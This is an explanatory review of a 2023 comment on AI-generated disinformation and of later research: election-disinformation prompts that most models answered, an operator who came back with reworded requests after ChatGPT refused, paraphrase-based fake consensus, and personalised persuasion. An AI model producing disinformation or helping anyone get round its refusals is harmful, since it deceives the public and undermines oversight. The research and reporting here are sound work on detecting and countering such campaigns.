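# "Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation": the 2023 comment by Stefan Feuerriegel and co-authors

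## What the comment argues and how it has been cited

*Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation*, by Feuerriegel, DiResta and colleagues, is a comment, or short argued piece, in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. It is about how generative AI (AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) changes the way deliberate falsehoods are made and recognized. The journal published it online on 20 November 2023, in volume 7, pages 1818 to 1821. The comment was peer reviewed, but it has only ten references and no new data, so its factual claims are only as strong as the earlier studies behind them.

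The seven authors came from several disciplines. Stefan Feuerriegel, the first author, headed the Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Management at LMU Munich. Renée DiResta, who studies the abuse of social media platforms, was at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Josh A. Goldstein worked on online manipulation and national security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Srijan Kumar was a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Michael Tomz was a political scientist at Stanford. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, in a centre that studies how people make decisions. Nicolas Pröllochs was in the business and economics department of JLU Giessen.

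DiResta and Goldstein had written about the problem before. In the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, a later interview with them both, DiResta recalled that the Stanford group got research access to GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020 and soon realised that propagandists would be able to use it. DiResta and Goldstein then described how such models could make influence operations (organised, often covert, campaigns to shape what an audience believes or does) cheaper and easier to scale up, and make their deceptive content better written. The 2023 comment continues that line of thought after the public release of ChatGPT and the image generators.

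### Basic terms

Feuerriegel and co-authors use "disinformation" broadly to mean content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, including propaganda and fake news. Misinformation is false or misleading content, regardless of the intent of the person who spreads it. Farooq and de Vreese (2025) also distinguish the two by intent, but they define disinformation as intended to harm as well as deceive.

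Intent is hard to observe because a false post looks the same whether its author invented it or sincerely believed it. A study that collects false posts from a platform therefore measures misinformation, and classifying those posts as disinformation requires a further inference. Authors who cite the comment use the two words fairly interchangeably, as does Feuerriegel when speaking to the public.

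Von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025), in *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a broader definition of "AI disinformation" that covers AI's influence on how people produce, spread, receive and perceive intentionally false content. It even includes the use of "AI-generated" as a label to discredit something true. The comment focuses more narrowly on the deceptive content itself. Two more terms recur in this literature. A deepfake is AI-made media that imitates a real person's face, voice or actions. Personalisation, or microtargeting, means fitting a message to the traits or beliefs of a group or an individual.

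### The argument

Feuerriegel and colleagues start by arguing that AI-generated disinformation differs from the older kind in scale, speed, ease of use and personalisation. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha later explained most of these differences in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024). An AI tool can write dozens of different false items about a single story, which makes the disinformation harder to moderate. It needs only seconds for each item, while a human author has to draft and edit, so it can outpace fact-checkers. It also requires no special skill, so many more people can use it to produce disinformation.

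AI-generated content looks real and people have trouble detecting it, so the signs within the content that readers used to rely on, such as clumsy grammar or odd lighting, become less useful. Readers then have to rely more on signs outside the content, such as its source.

Feuerriegel and co-authors then turn to remedies. Fact-checking and media literacy training date from a time when people wrote the falsehoods, and teaching readers to look for mistakes may do little against text that has none. Researchers therefore need to test the existing defences again. Policymakers also need causal evidence of how exposure to AI-generated disinformation affects people and whether a given remedy changes that effect. Survey and platform data cannot easily provide this evidence. If people who saw a fake hold the false belief more often than people who did not, the fake may have convinced them, or they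 may have come across it because they already moved among others who believed it. An experiment that randomly assigns who sees the fake can separate these two explanations.

In the abstract, Feuerriegel and colleagues state as fact that generative AI has made realistic disinformation easy to create and that people find it hard to detect. They say only that this disinformation "may" damage public trust and that existing ways to judge whether online information is reliable "may" fail. In the body of the comment, they only suggest that people with low media literacy are especially vulnerable.

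The comment's firm claims concern what the tools can produce, and its tentative claims concern how this affects people and their defences. Anyone who cites the comment as evidence of harm is therefore citing a conjecture. This division is reasonable in a call for research, which would have little point if the effects were already known.

### Feuerriegel's own emphasis

On the day the comment appeared, Feuerriegel's university, LMU Munich, published an interview with him, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), in which he said which actors worried him most. He was less worried about private individuals who spread falsehoods with ChatGPT or DALL·E, OpenAI's chatbot and image generator, because they rarely have the reach, or even the wish, to exercise much influence. He was more concerned about actors who run large campaigns and can adapt the tools or build their own without safeguards. The worst,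 he said, would be a state actor in a non-democratic country with a political agenda. He pointed to the effort behind pro-Russian propaganda during the invasion of Ukraine and thought it naive to expect the agencies responsible not to use the new tools. He said AI-made material was already appearing in armed conflicts, but his case about state agencies rested on motive and opportunity, and he named no campaign in which one had used generative AI.

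This emphasis on states is slightly at odds with the comment's point about ease of use. State propaganda agencies have always had people who could write a post or doctor a photograph, so if states are the main danger, a lower barrier to entry matters less than volume, speed and the quality of the deception. DiResta's later remarks to the McCourt School are consistent with this view. She said that older fake accounts often gave themselves away with misused slang or copied text, whereas generative AI writes convincingly for a particular community, and newer systems let a fake account hold a conversation. Yet Feuerriegel's opening example was the picture of Pope Francis that went viral in the spring of 2023, which he used to show that one person with no special skills could quickly make dozens of versions.

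He also said that a campaign could tailor its messages to each target group's religion, gender or political convictions to stir up rage or hatred. Bots could write to people individually and answer their replies, and scammers could fake a phone call in a relative's voice.

According to the comment's abstract, some approaches to judging reliability may no longer work. Feuerriegel was blunter in the LMU Munich interview, saying that the content itself has no telltale signs, or soon won't. Image generators at the time still drew hands with too many or too few fingers, but he expected visible improvement within months. He added that pictures in a social media feed are often too small for anyone to spot such mistakes anyway. That leaves readers to rely on sources they already trust or do their own research, and he warned that people who spread false claims can push AI-made websites up the search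 rankings, which makes that research less reliable.

When the interviewer asked about countermeasures, Feuerriegel put the platforms' duties first. Platforms, unlike users, can see whether a person or a program is behind an account, and he thought many could filter far more than they do. They can also remind users to check what they read. He put public training in digital literacy second, with courses that keep up with the technology, and regulation third. He called regulation a prickly topic because of freedom of speech, but thought the European Parliament could arrive at good rules fairly quickly.

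He acknowledged the limits of fact-checking and watermarks. Human fact-checkers need up to 24 hours to verify a story, which may have gone viral long before then. Watermarks, which are hidden machine-readable signals that AI made an item, help only if platforms cooperate, because an item that Twitter filters out can still spread on WhatsApp. Some actors will also build tools that add no watermark. This objection applies especially to the state agencies he fears most, because they have the means to build such tools. Similarly, Goldstein says in the McCourt School interview that when one platform removes propagandists' fake accounts, they move to other platforms that are unwilling or unable to track them.

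### How later authors use the comment

Later works cite the comment as background for the claim that AI fakes are convincing, as the reason for a new study, or in support of using AI against falsehoods. The three citing works below cover these uses, but they are a small sample, and two of them share an author with the comment. They can show whether and how particular claims change when cited, but very little about how researchers more widely interpret the comment.

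Bashardoust and colleagues cite the comment to motivate an experiment. They credit it with three threat factors, which they call scale, speed and usability, but leave out personalisation. The omission fits their experiment, in which nobody received a tailored message. For the claim that AI-made falsehoods are hard to detect, they cite an earlier experiment on AI-written tweets instead of the comment. This is better practice because it refers readers to data.

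Feuerriegel and co-authors ran their own experiment, in which 988 participants in the United States each rated 20 short false statements about COVID-19. Ten were written by people and collected from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and an earlier study. GPT-4 wrote the other ten in response to a one-line request for an incorrect statement about the disease. Participants did not know that every statement was false or that AI had written any of them. They judged the accuracy of each statement on a five-point scale and said whether they would share it on social media. They rated the AI-written statements as less accurate than the human-written ones but were about equally willing to share both. The correlation between perceived accuracy and willingness to share was only 0.162, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

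These results matter for the comment's unqualified claim about detection because readers can easily infer too much from it. People can fail to notice that a machine wrote something and still find it implausible, and they may share it without believing it. The difficulty of detecting AI-generated text is therefore weaker evidence of harm than it seems.

However, the experiment has limits. The human-written items had already attracted enough attention for fact-checkers or researchers to pick them up, while the AI-written ones were first attempts from a very plain prompt, so the comparison is probably biased in favor of the human authors. The participants also likely read more carefully than someone scrolling through a feed, since only 1,185 of the 3,610 people the researchers first recruited passed the attention tests and finished.

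*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), by Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, makes the heaviest use of the comment as background. It cites the comment more than fifteen times, for points that range from the realism of deepfakes to the duties of platforms and the need for more research. The study covers 82,076 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for users to write and rate notes that add context to such posts. One of its three authors also co-wrote the comment.

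Drolsbach and colleagues keep some of the comment's caution. Citing it together with an older study, they write that people with low media literacy "may be particularly susceptible". This wording presents the point as a suggestion, although a hurried reader could take it for a finding because the sentence has two references.

Elsewhere, Drolsbach and colleagues cite the comment without its hedging. Feuerriegel and co-authors wrote that AI-made disinformation may undermine public trust, but Drolsbach and colleagues call AI-generated misinformation a growing challenge to user trust, citing the comment among other sources. They also state without qualification that its scale, many languages and mix of media pose significant challenges to existing defences, at one point citing only the comment. The clearest example is where they introduce their analysis of believability. They cite only the comment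 for the claim that AI models become better able to produce credible misinformation as they get better at imitating human communication, although the AI-made posts in their own data were less believable than the rest.

Both statements can be true, because what a model can produce differs from what people post with it on X, and Community Notes catch only the fakes that somebody noticed. But a four-page comment without data is not enough on its own to support an empirical claim of this kind. Repeating the claim adds no independent support either, because Pröllochs is an author of both texts. He may well have had good reasons to be more confident by 2025 than in 2023, but if so, the 2025 text should have cited the newer evidence.

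Drolsbach and colleagues make a smaller mistake of the same sort when they list the COVID-19 experiment among studies of how well people detect AI-generated content, which they say typically find the task very hard. The experiment's participants rated how accurate each item was and how willing they were to share it, and did not know that AI was involved.

Von Sikorski and Hameleers share no author with the comment and use it quite differently. In their essay introducing a special issue of *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, they cite it mainly for the idea that AI can help to detect and combat falsehoods, and once for the difficulty of doing so. The comment's abstract discusses threats and the research they call for but doesn't mention AI as a remedy, so the special issue emphasizes what was at most a secondary theme. They say only that AI "holds promise", and they draw their evidence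 from sources other than the comment. In one experiment they describe, readers judged a fact-check with less partisan bias when its label named AI as the source than when it named human experts. In another, fact-checks improved truth discernment, the ability to believe true items more than false ones, even when readers knew that AI had played a part.

Von Sikorski and Hameleers are less certain than Feuerriegel and co-authors about the size of the threat. They think it is too early to say whether the fears are justified, and they point to experiments in which deepfakes had no stronger effect than other kinds of disinformation. They also note that calling content disinformation or a deepfake can lower people's trust in accurate news, so some of the loss of trust that Feuerriegel and co-authors feared could come from the warnings, whether or not the fakes fool anyone.

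## Scale, speed and cost of production

Three of the comment's four factors (scale, speed and ease of use) concern how disinformation is made. Scale covers the number of languages as well as the number of versions of a story. Feuerriegel and co-authors also say that costs fall, but give no figure.

The cost of a disinformation campaign is easy to confuse with its output (how much it produces), its reach (how many people see it) and its effect (what those people then believe or do). A rise in one does not imply a rise in the next. A website can double its output without gaining readers, and a fake seen by millions may have convinced almost nobody. Later research provides a good deal of evidence on output, less on reach and very little on cost.

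### Ease of use and cost

The comment was right about ease of use. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues wrote 2,200 requests for material that a disinformation campaign in a British election would need: fake news articles, fake account profiles, posts and replies. Some asked for false voting dates in a particular area, others for invented scandals about members of Parliament. They gave the requests to 13 language models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024), without using tricks to get around the safeguards. Most of the models complied. The few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections, so their safeguards were probably responding to the topic more than to the intent.

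A refusal may not stop a determined user either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help with a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked for help with the wording. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models that the operators ran themselves.

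Traceability may deter people more than price does. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) report that Indian fact-checkers told them use of the voice-cloning tool ElevenLabs fell when the company began to charge a dollar a month. The researchers attribute the drop to the payment details, which tied each user to a real identity.

Cost is much harder to estimate. Williams and colleagues conclude that language models can supply such campaigns "at far lower costs than traditional methods". Their example of the traditional method is Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week around the 2016 US election. That is two or three items per person each week, which suggests that the staff spent much of their time on work other than writing, presumably running the 470 pages, accounts and groups where the items appeared. If so, generating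 the text for free would have eliminated only part of the cost.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, had collected nearly every article on the site before the exposure, and they dated the operators' switch to generative AI to 20 September 2023.

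Until then the operators had copied articles word for word from a few outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the source's name with their own site's. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles other outlets had published the same day. One article included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained parts of the operators' instructions, such as a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to rewrite.

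Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of more than 90 a day. After the switch, daily output was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. They chose that baseline because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump in weekly output at the switch. The earlier drop is more likely to distort this analysis, because the method relies heavily on the weeks nearest the switch.

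The dip also makes the cause less certain, because operators who go quiet and return with a new method may have new staff, money or orders as well. Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out other internal changes, and they could not observe what the operation spent.

Before using AI, the operators copied articles, which takes seconds, so faster writing cannot explain why their output more than doubled. More likely, they had been short of articles to copy, because the text already had to have the right slant and the few outlets that supplied it published a limited amount. Once a model could translate articles and change their tone, the operators could also use Russian state media and Fox News.

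Wack and colleagues tried to measure this widening with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. The model, which used 28 topics for each period, gives every article a share pᵢ for each topic i, and the article's entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and grows as the shares become more equal. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, this is like going from 1.3 equally weighted topics per article to 1.6.

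Wack and colleagues read the rise as a sign that the site covered more subjects. But the measure is an average over single articles, so it shows how mixed the typical article was, and it could rise even if the site published the same mixture every day. The longer list of sources is better evidence of breadth. A separate classifier also found much more content about guns and crime in October than in June, even after the researchers controlled for mentions of Ukraine and Israel. They could not tell whether the operators intended that shift.

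The researchers ran a survey experiment to test whether the increase in output had made the propaganda less persuasive. The 880 American participants read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the operators had copied and ten that AI had rewritten. Both kinds raised agreement with the article's main claim. The copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The experiment found no clear loss of persuasiveness, but it used only 20 articles on one subject and does not establish that the two kinds are equally persuasive. It also did not measure reach, because the researchers gave participants the articles to read.

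DC Weekly reached people, though probably not because it published so much. Its operators used the site to launder more than a dozen invented stories, most of them about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated the claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the large amount of borrowed news served mainly to make the site look genuine. If so, AI helped invented stories like the yacht claim only indirectly.

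### AI-generated posts on X

Data from a single site cannot establish how AI-made falsehoods fare in general. Drolsbach and colleagues come closer by studying 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. They used a language model to read the Community Notes on each post and counted the post as AI-generated if at least one note said it was. By this measure, 6,024 posts (7.33%) were AI-generated.

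The same model then rated the posts themselves. It put 77% of the AI-generated posts in the lowest class for believability, compared with 62% of the others. For harm, it put 38% of the AI-generated posts and 28% of the others in the lowest class. Drolsbach and colleagues write that AI-generated misinformation is "perceived" as less believable, but these ratings came from a model that had been told users had flagged every post. In a check on pairs of posts, three human coders mostly agreed with the model.

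The AI-generated posts nevertheless drew 15.91% more reposts, 19.25% more likes and 12.28% more views, after controls for subject, tone, type of media, account characteristics, month and other factors. Believability does not seem to be the reason, since the more believable posts across the whole dataset got fewer likes and views. Nearly a fifth of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, twice the share among the other posts. People can share a funny picture without believing it, so these figures are evidence of the posts' reach but hardly any evidence that they influenced people.

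All these figures cover only posts with a note that users rated as helpful. Someone has to see the post, realise that it misleads and write the note, and then raters with differing views have to endorse it. The figures therefore exclude fakes that nobody sees and fakes that fool everybody. This means that 7.33% is not the share of AI content in all misinformation on X, and the low believability may partly be because crude fakes are easier to catch.

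The figure for extra reposts could be biased in either direction. If users can spot an AI image quickly, such posts may get notes while their audience is still small, and the sample then understates how far they spread. The counting rule has the opposite effect, because widely seen posts probably collect more notes, and each further note is another chance for someone to mention AI. This effect is probably small, since there were only about 1.15 notes per post, but the 16% difference is not very large either.

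The accounts fit the claim about ease of use fairly well. Those that posted AI-generated items were younger on average, had fewer followers and had fewer flagged posts each (1.44 against 2.43), so the AI fakes were less concentrated among a few people. Still, the average follower count was about 596,000, which must be inflated by a few huge accounts and is a poor guide to the typical poster's following.

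### Is distribution the real bottleneck?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that a larger supply of misinformation changes little. More supply leads to more spread only if falsehoods were scarce before or if people wanted more of them than they could find, and Simon and colleagues think neither is true. False stories were already cheap to make, and many go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they differ from others in their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not in their access to it. Attention is also limited, so only so many things can go viral.

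Their argument about quality is similar. People mostly read mainstream news, which AI can also improve. For AI to shift the balance towards misinformation, it would have to increase misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases that of reliable content.

Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", because the hard part of disinformation has always been distributing it.

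One of OpenAI's cases comes close to testing whether a post's reach depends on the account's following. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but wording is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. OpenAI (2025) found much the same with "Stop News", an operation that posted videos with an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. Its main X account had 172 followers, and although its YouTube videos had some 255,000 views in total, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had cited or shared them.

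The best reply to the objection is that production and distribution are harder to separate than it implies. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. They spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who work against manipulation and, in India, also to influencers and political consultants. One Indian influencer explained that paid hashtag campaigns used to be recognisable because the captions were too alike, and that ChatGPT now varies them. The operators still paid people to post, since labour was cheap. AI text helped with distribution because fewer people recognised the posts as spam.

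Daepp and colleagues also describe a grey market in which campaigns hire influencers, pay content farms for posts or message voters directly on encrypted apps. A campaign that saves money on writing can spend more on reaching people in these ways. But this market shows only that campaigns can buy reach, and AI has not obviously made reach cheaper.

The argument from demand depends on readers choosing what they read. Taiwanese interviewees worried more that junk would crowd out other content. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which junk traffic blocks a website whether or not anyone wants it. Speed probably matters most while people are still working out what has happened. A flurry of posts varied using AI appeared at such a moment, after a mistranslated government alert described a satellite flyover as a missile launch.

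Language is another weak point in the objection. Simon and colleagues grant that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with strong media, and that the harm could be greater elsewhere. In Taiwan, foreign accounts had long given themselves away through mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters into traditional ones, and AI helps operators avoid these mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, noticed accounts that argued on a Taiwanese forum while also joining American debates in good English, faster than real Taiwanese users could have translated.

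Interviews can establish that people use AI in these ways, but not how much difference it makes. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their knowledge of the attackers there is second-hand. Their interviewees also saw far fewer deceptive deepfakes than expected. Daepp and colleagues attribute this more to legal risk, reputation and social context than to any technical obstacle. The objection seems right about the ordinary case, a false post for a general audience in a rich country. It is less convincing where a campaign aims to flood a conversation, or where language used to be the obstacle.

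### Campaigns found in 2026

OpenAI has published several reports this year on campaigns that used ChatGPT. It rates many of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* gives the institute's rating and Telegram following. OpenAI's newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October.

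| Campaign and month of report | Main use of ChatGPT | How far it got | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", China, June | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement on X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia, August | Social media posts | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food" (Rybar), Russia, February | Posts and translations | Large accounts on X and Telegram | High 3 |
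| "No Bell", Russia, February | Long articles and posts | African news websites | Low 4 |
| "Dark Clark", Russia, October | Internal reports | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The campaigns that relied on quantity did worst. "No Bell" got its rating from articles by Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. An Iranian campaign in the October report tried both methods. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its operators generated batches of comments that hardly anyone liked or answered. They also used ChatGPT to improve articles by seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles. Here AI made it easier to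 reach an audience that someone else had built, which supports the reply to the bottleneck objection better than any large volume of posts does.

"Dark Clark" was the first level 5 campaign that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and it seems to have relied least on AI. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior, though they also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. But Antoniuk reports that much of what their fake research centre published was original work by staff in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI itself concluded that the October campaigns resembled those of the pre-AI age and "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

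These cases are a skewed sample. OpenAI sees the use of its own models, but it can miss operators who run open models on their own machines, and it may miss more careful operators in general. It also had a stake in the June report, since one of the Chinese campaigns opposed the building of AI data centres and the other had ties to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT.

The staff and budgets described in the reports suggest that writing was never the main expense. The Chinese operation that targeted Takaichi employed at least hundreds of people alongside its AI models. The Rybar user drafted plans to interfere in African elections using local agents and large events, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

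Cheap text may matter more for small firms that sell influence campaigns. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, told Axios that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer them (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*). OpenAI's cases include a for-hire operator in Pakistan and a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, though neither case shows that the firm owed its business to AI. Axios also describes leaked documents in which another Chinese company, GoLaxy, appears to use AI personas for campaigns in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denies the claims.

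## Persuasion and personalisation

Feuerriegel and co-authors wrote that personalisation, the last of their four factors, may make disinformation campaigns more persuasive. They asked researchers to test this with messages tailored to the reader and with one-to-one chats.

A fair test of personalisation compares a tailored message with an untailored one from the same author. If researchers compare the tailored message only with no message, they may learn that it persuades, but a generic message might have done just as well. This matters because AI could make a campaign more persuasive without any information about its audience, for example by writing a better article, imitating many people who seem to agree independently, or arguing with one reader at length.

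### A single article

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues report a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults. Two of the five authors, Goldstein and Tomz, also co-wrote the comment. The team took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as a guide to style, and had the model write three versions.

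Each respondent read articles on two of the six subjects and said whether they agreed with the main claims, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Their answers on the other four subjects served as the control.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
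| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than the propagandists, and a little human help closed the gap. In the last row, GPT-3 appears to beat the propagandists, but the comparison favours it because Goldstein and colleagues chose its best article on each subject by how many respondents agreed after reading it. Even among three equally good articles, one will score highest by luck, and nobody selected the human articles this way. The original propaganda was also a weak benchmark, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. The experiment is therefore evidence that GPT-3 can match human propaganda of modest quality.

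The near doubling of agreement is also easy to overinterpret. Respondents answered right after reading and saw no opposing arguments, and many probably had no firm opinion on subjects such as medical shortages in Syria.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but size alone did not make later models much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, and a model that already does this reliably has little to gain from being larger.

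*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared AI with human persuaders by combining 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-3 experiment. It found almost no difference overall, with a Hedges' g of 0.02 (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples). However, about three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies, which mixed short texts with live chats and used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one study, and newer experiments have superseded it for chats.

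### Many voices with one message

Goldstein and colleagues suspected that testing one article understated the danger, because a propagandist could use AI to repeat the same story in many different wordings. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They collected tweets that many accounts had copied word for word in two American campaigns, #StopTheSteal (about the 2020 election) and #Plandemic (about COVID-19), and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. They call the result "AIPasta", after "copypasta", internet slang for copied text. The paraphrases had a 44% more varied vocabulary than the original tweets and nearly the same meaning.

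The researchers then showed posts to 1,200 Americans. In the two repetition groups, seven out of ten posts carried the campaign's message, either copied or paraphrased. Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in the false claims. The two largest increases, each about 0.13 points on a six-point scale, were in belief in the exact claim after paraphrased posts (P = 0.091) and in belief in a related claim after copied posts (P = 0.051).

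People who saw the paraphrases gave slightly higher estimates of how many others believed the campaign's story, by 1.7 points (0.2 to 3.2). For the copied posts the increase was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Dash and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the two groups directly, so the results don't show that only paraphrasing creates a false impression of consensus.

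The results on sharing are more tentative. Copied posts made people less willing to share, while paraphrased posts had no clear effect. AI may therefore help a campaign avoid the irritation that obvious copying causes, though again the direct comparison was not statistically significant (P = 0.075). In an exploratory analysis, the paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but that result was only just significant (P = 0.046) and needs to be replicated.

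Dash and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound, since real campaigns repeat themselves over weeks. But seven posts out of ten is far more than most feeds contain. Both groups also rated the posts above 5 out of 6 for intent to persuade, so the varied wording did not hide the campaign. The choice of claims is a bigger problem, because most Americans had long since made up their minds about both claims by mid-2024, when the experiment ran. Repetition works best on claims people are unsure of, so a new rumour might well have had more effect.

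### Messages tailored to the reader

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, come closest to the fair test described above. Their web application inserted participants' self-reported attributes, such as age, education, religion and party, into a prompt, and GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Other participants got a generic message or one tailored to the wrong attributes. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 more attributes did not make its messages more persuasive.

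The researchers suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people, or that GPT-4 estimates the views of groups such as older Democrats too crudely. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that a null result from one model and one style of prompt does not prove that tailoring cannot work.

Messages tailored to the wrong attributes did worst, at 3.12 points, significantly below the generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) similarly reports that correctly personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies, while wrongly personalised ones did worse in both. A campaign with poor data about its audience might therefore do better to use generic messages.

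The most favourable evidence on written messages comes from Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements for people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. British participants rated an advertisement slightly more persuasive the better it matched their personality. The researchers estimate from a simulation that matching could win over about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 who see such advertisements.

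The estimate of 2,490 depends on treating a rating above the midpoint of the scale as persuasion. People can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, cite research in which perceived and actual effectiveness hardly correlated. Because the evidence is so divided, the estimate is not a safe basis for predicting votes.

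For a while, personal data seemed to matter more in live debate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each debate a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents, both human and GPT-4, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent without it. When GPT-4 did not have the information, the increase was 22% and not statistically significant. The information did not make human debaters more persuasive.

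These results could easily be misread as proof that personalisation works, but one significant and one non-significant result do not show that the difference between them is significant. The paper originally reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) attributed that figure to a calculation error and changed it to P = 0.07. The estimate still favours personalisation, with 49% higher odds, but the confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds to more than double.

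The largest experiments found that personalisation makes AI slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses in Britain after chats with 19 models on 707 political issues. They tried three ways of using personal data: putting the participant's views into the prompt, training the model on personalised conversations, and training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that individual. Together these added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average chat moved opinion.

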